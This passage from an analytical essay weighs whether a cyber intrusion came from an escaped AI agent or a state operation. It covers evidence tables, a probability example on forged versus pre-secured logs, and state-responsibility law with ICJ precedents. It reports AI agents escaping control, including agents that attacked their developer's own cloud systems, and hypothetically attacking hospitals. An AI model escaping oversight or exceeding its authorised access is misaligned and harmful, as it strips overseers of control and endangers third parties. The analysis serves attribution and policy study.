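| Evidence | Points towards an escape | Points towards an operation | How it could mislead |
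|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | A test with no connection to the victim | The victim or its systems as a target | A state could hide the order in a false test |
| Timing of the admission | A warning before anyone made an accusation | An explanation only after exposure | An innocent government may not know yet |
| Attempts to stop the agent | Immediate shutdown and calls to victims | The agent keeps running | A state could stop it after getting what it wanted |
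| Stolen data | Nobody read it | Intelligence officers received or used it | Officers could find and use data from a real escape |
| Other victims | The agent also attacked its own developer | It avoided domestic and friendly networks | A state could include a harmless attack on itself |

OpenAI's case had several signs of an escape, including the agents' attack on OpenAI's own cloud systems. A rival government could offer the same kind of evidence, but it would have to disclose records it normally keeps secret.

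The value of those records depends on how easily a guilty government could forge them. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts think there is a 75% chance that a rival ordered an intrusion. An innocent rival could produce convincing logs of an escape 60% of the time, since some records would be missing or too secret to show. A guilty rival could forge them 30% of the time, or only 3% of the time if an outside body already held the hashes.

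| What the rival produces | Probability of guilt with ordinary logs | With hashes held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing logs | 60% | 13% |
| No convincing logs | 84% | 88% |

Logs secured in advance could nearly clear the rival, which would remain the main suspect if it had only ordinary logs. This gives careful governments a reason to secure their logs before an incident. The 3% figure might be too low for a state that planned the excuse from the beginning, because it could write false logs and send their hashes on schedule.

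### What a state is responsible for

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that autonomous cyber operations raise mostly familiar legal questions, but increase the risk that a state will break the law unintentionally. The usual starting point for deciding whether a state is responsible is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations if the conduct is legally attributable to it.

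| What really happened | Is the intrusion legally the state's act? |
|---|---|
| Officials ordered it | Yes |
| A military agent went beyond its orders | Probably |
| A private company's agent escaped | Usually not, but the state may have failed in a duty of its own |
| A private company acted on the state's instructions | Yes |

An army is an organ of the state, so Article 4 attributes its conduct to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Courts have not decided how that rule applies to software that chooses its own actions, though some legal scholars would treat a fully autonomous weapon much like a state organ. Malik and colleagues avoid the question by basing responsibility on the military's decision to deploy the system. If the agent escaped during a test, investigators might have to rely on the decision to run the test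 instead.

Under Article 8, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which held that even American help with financing, organising, equipping and planning was not enough to make the Contra rebels' abuses American acts. A government that wanted a legally useful excuse would therefore prefer the escaped agent to belong to a private company.

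That excuse may not cover what the government did after it learned of the escape. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A government that knew an AI agent was attacking foreign hospitals from its territory and kept quiet could face a similar argument. States disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace, and the corresponding UN norm is voluntary.

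Whether the denial is true matters most when the victim is considering force. A state may owe compensation for harm caused by its military's escaped AI agent, but an accident is a much weaker basis for claiming self-defence than a deliberate attack. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach. If the accuser takes them against a state that was not responsible, they remain unlawful, even if the mistake was honest.

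A court is unlikely to settle that question in time. In April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. The International Court of Justice did not rule until 2003, when it found the evidence of Iran's responsibility for the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It rejected the American claim of self-defence but refused Iran compensation, because the attacks had not breached the treaty under which Iran had sued.
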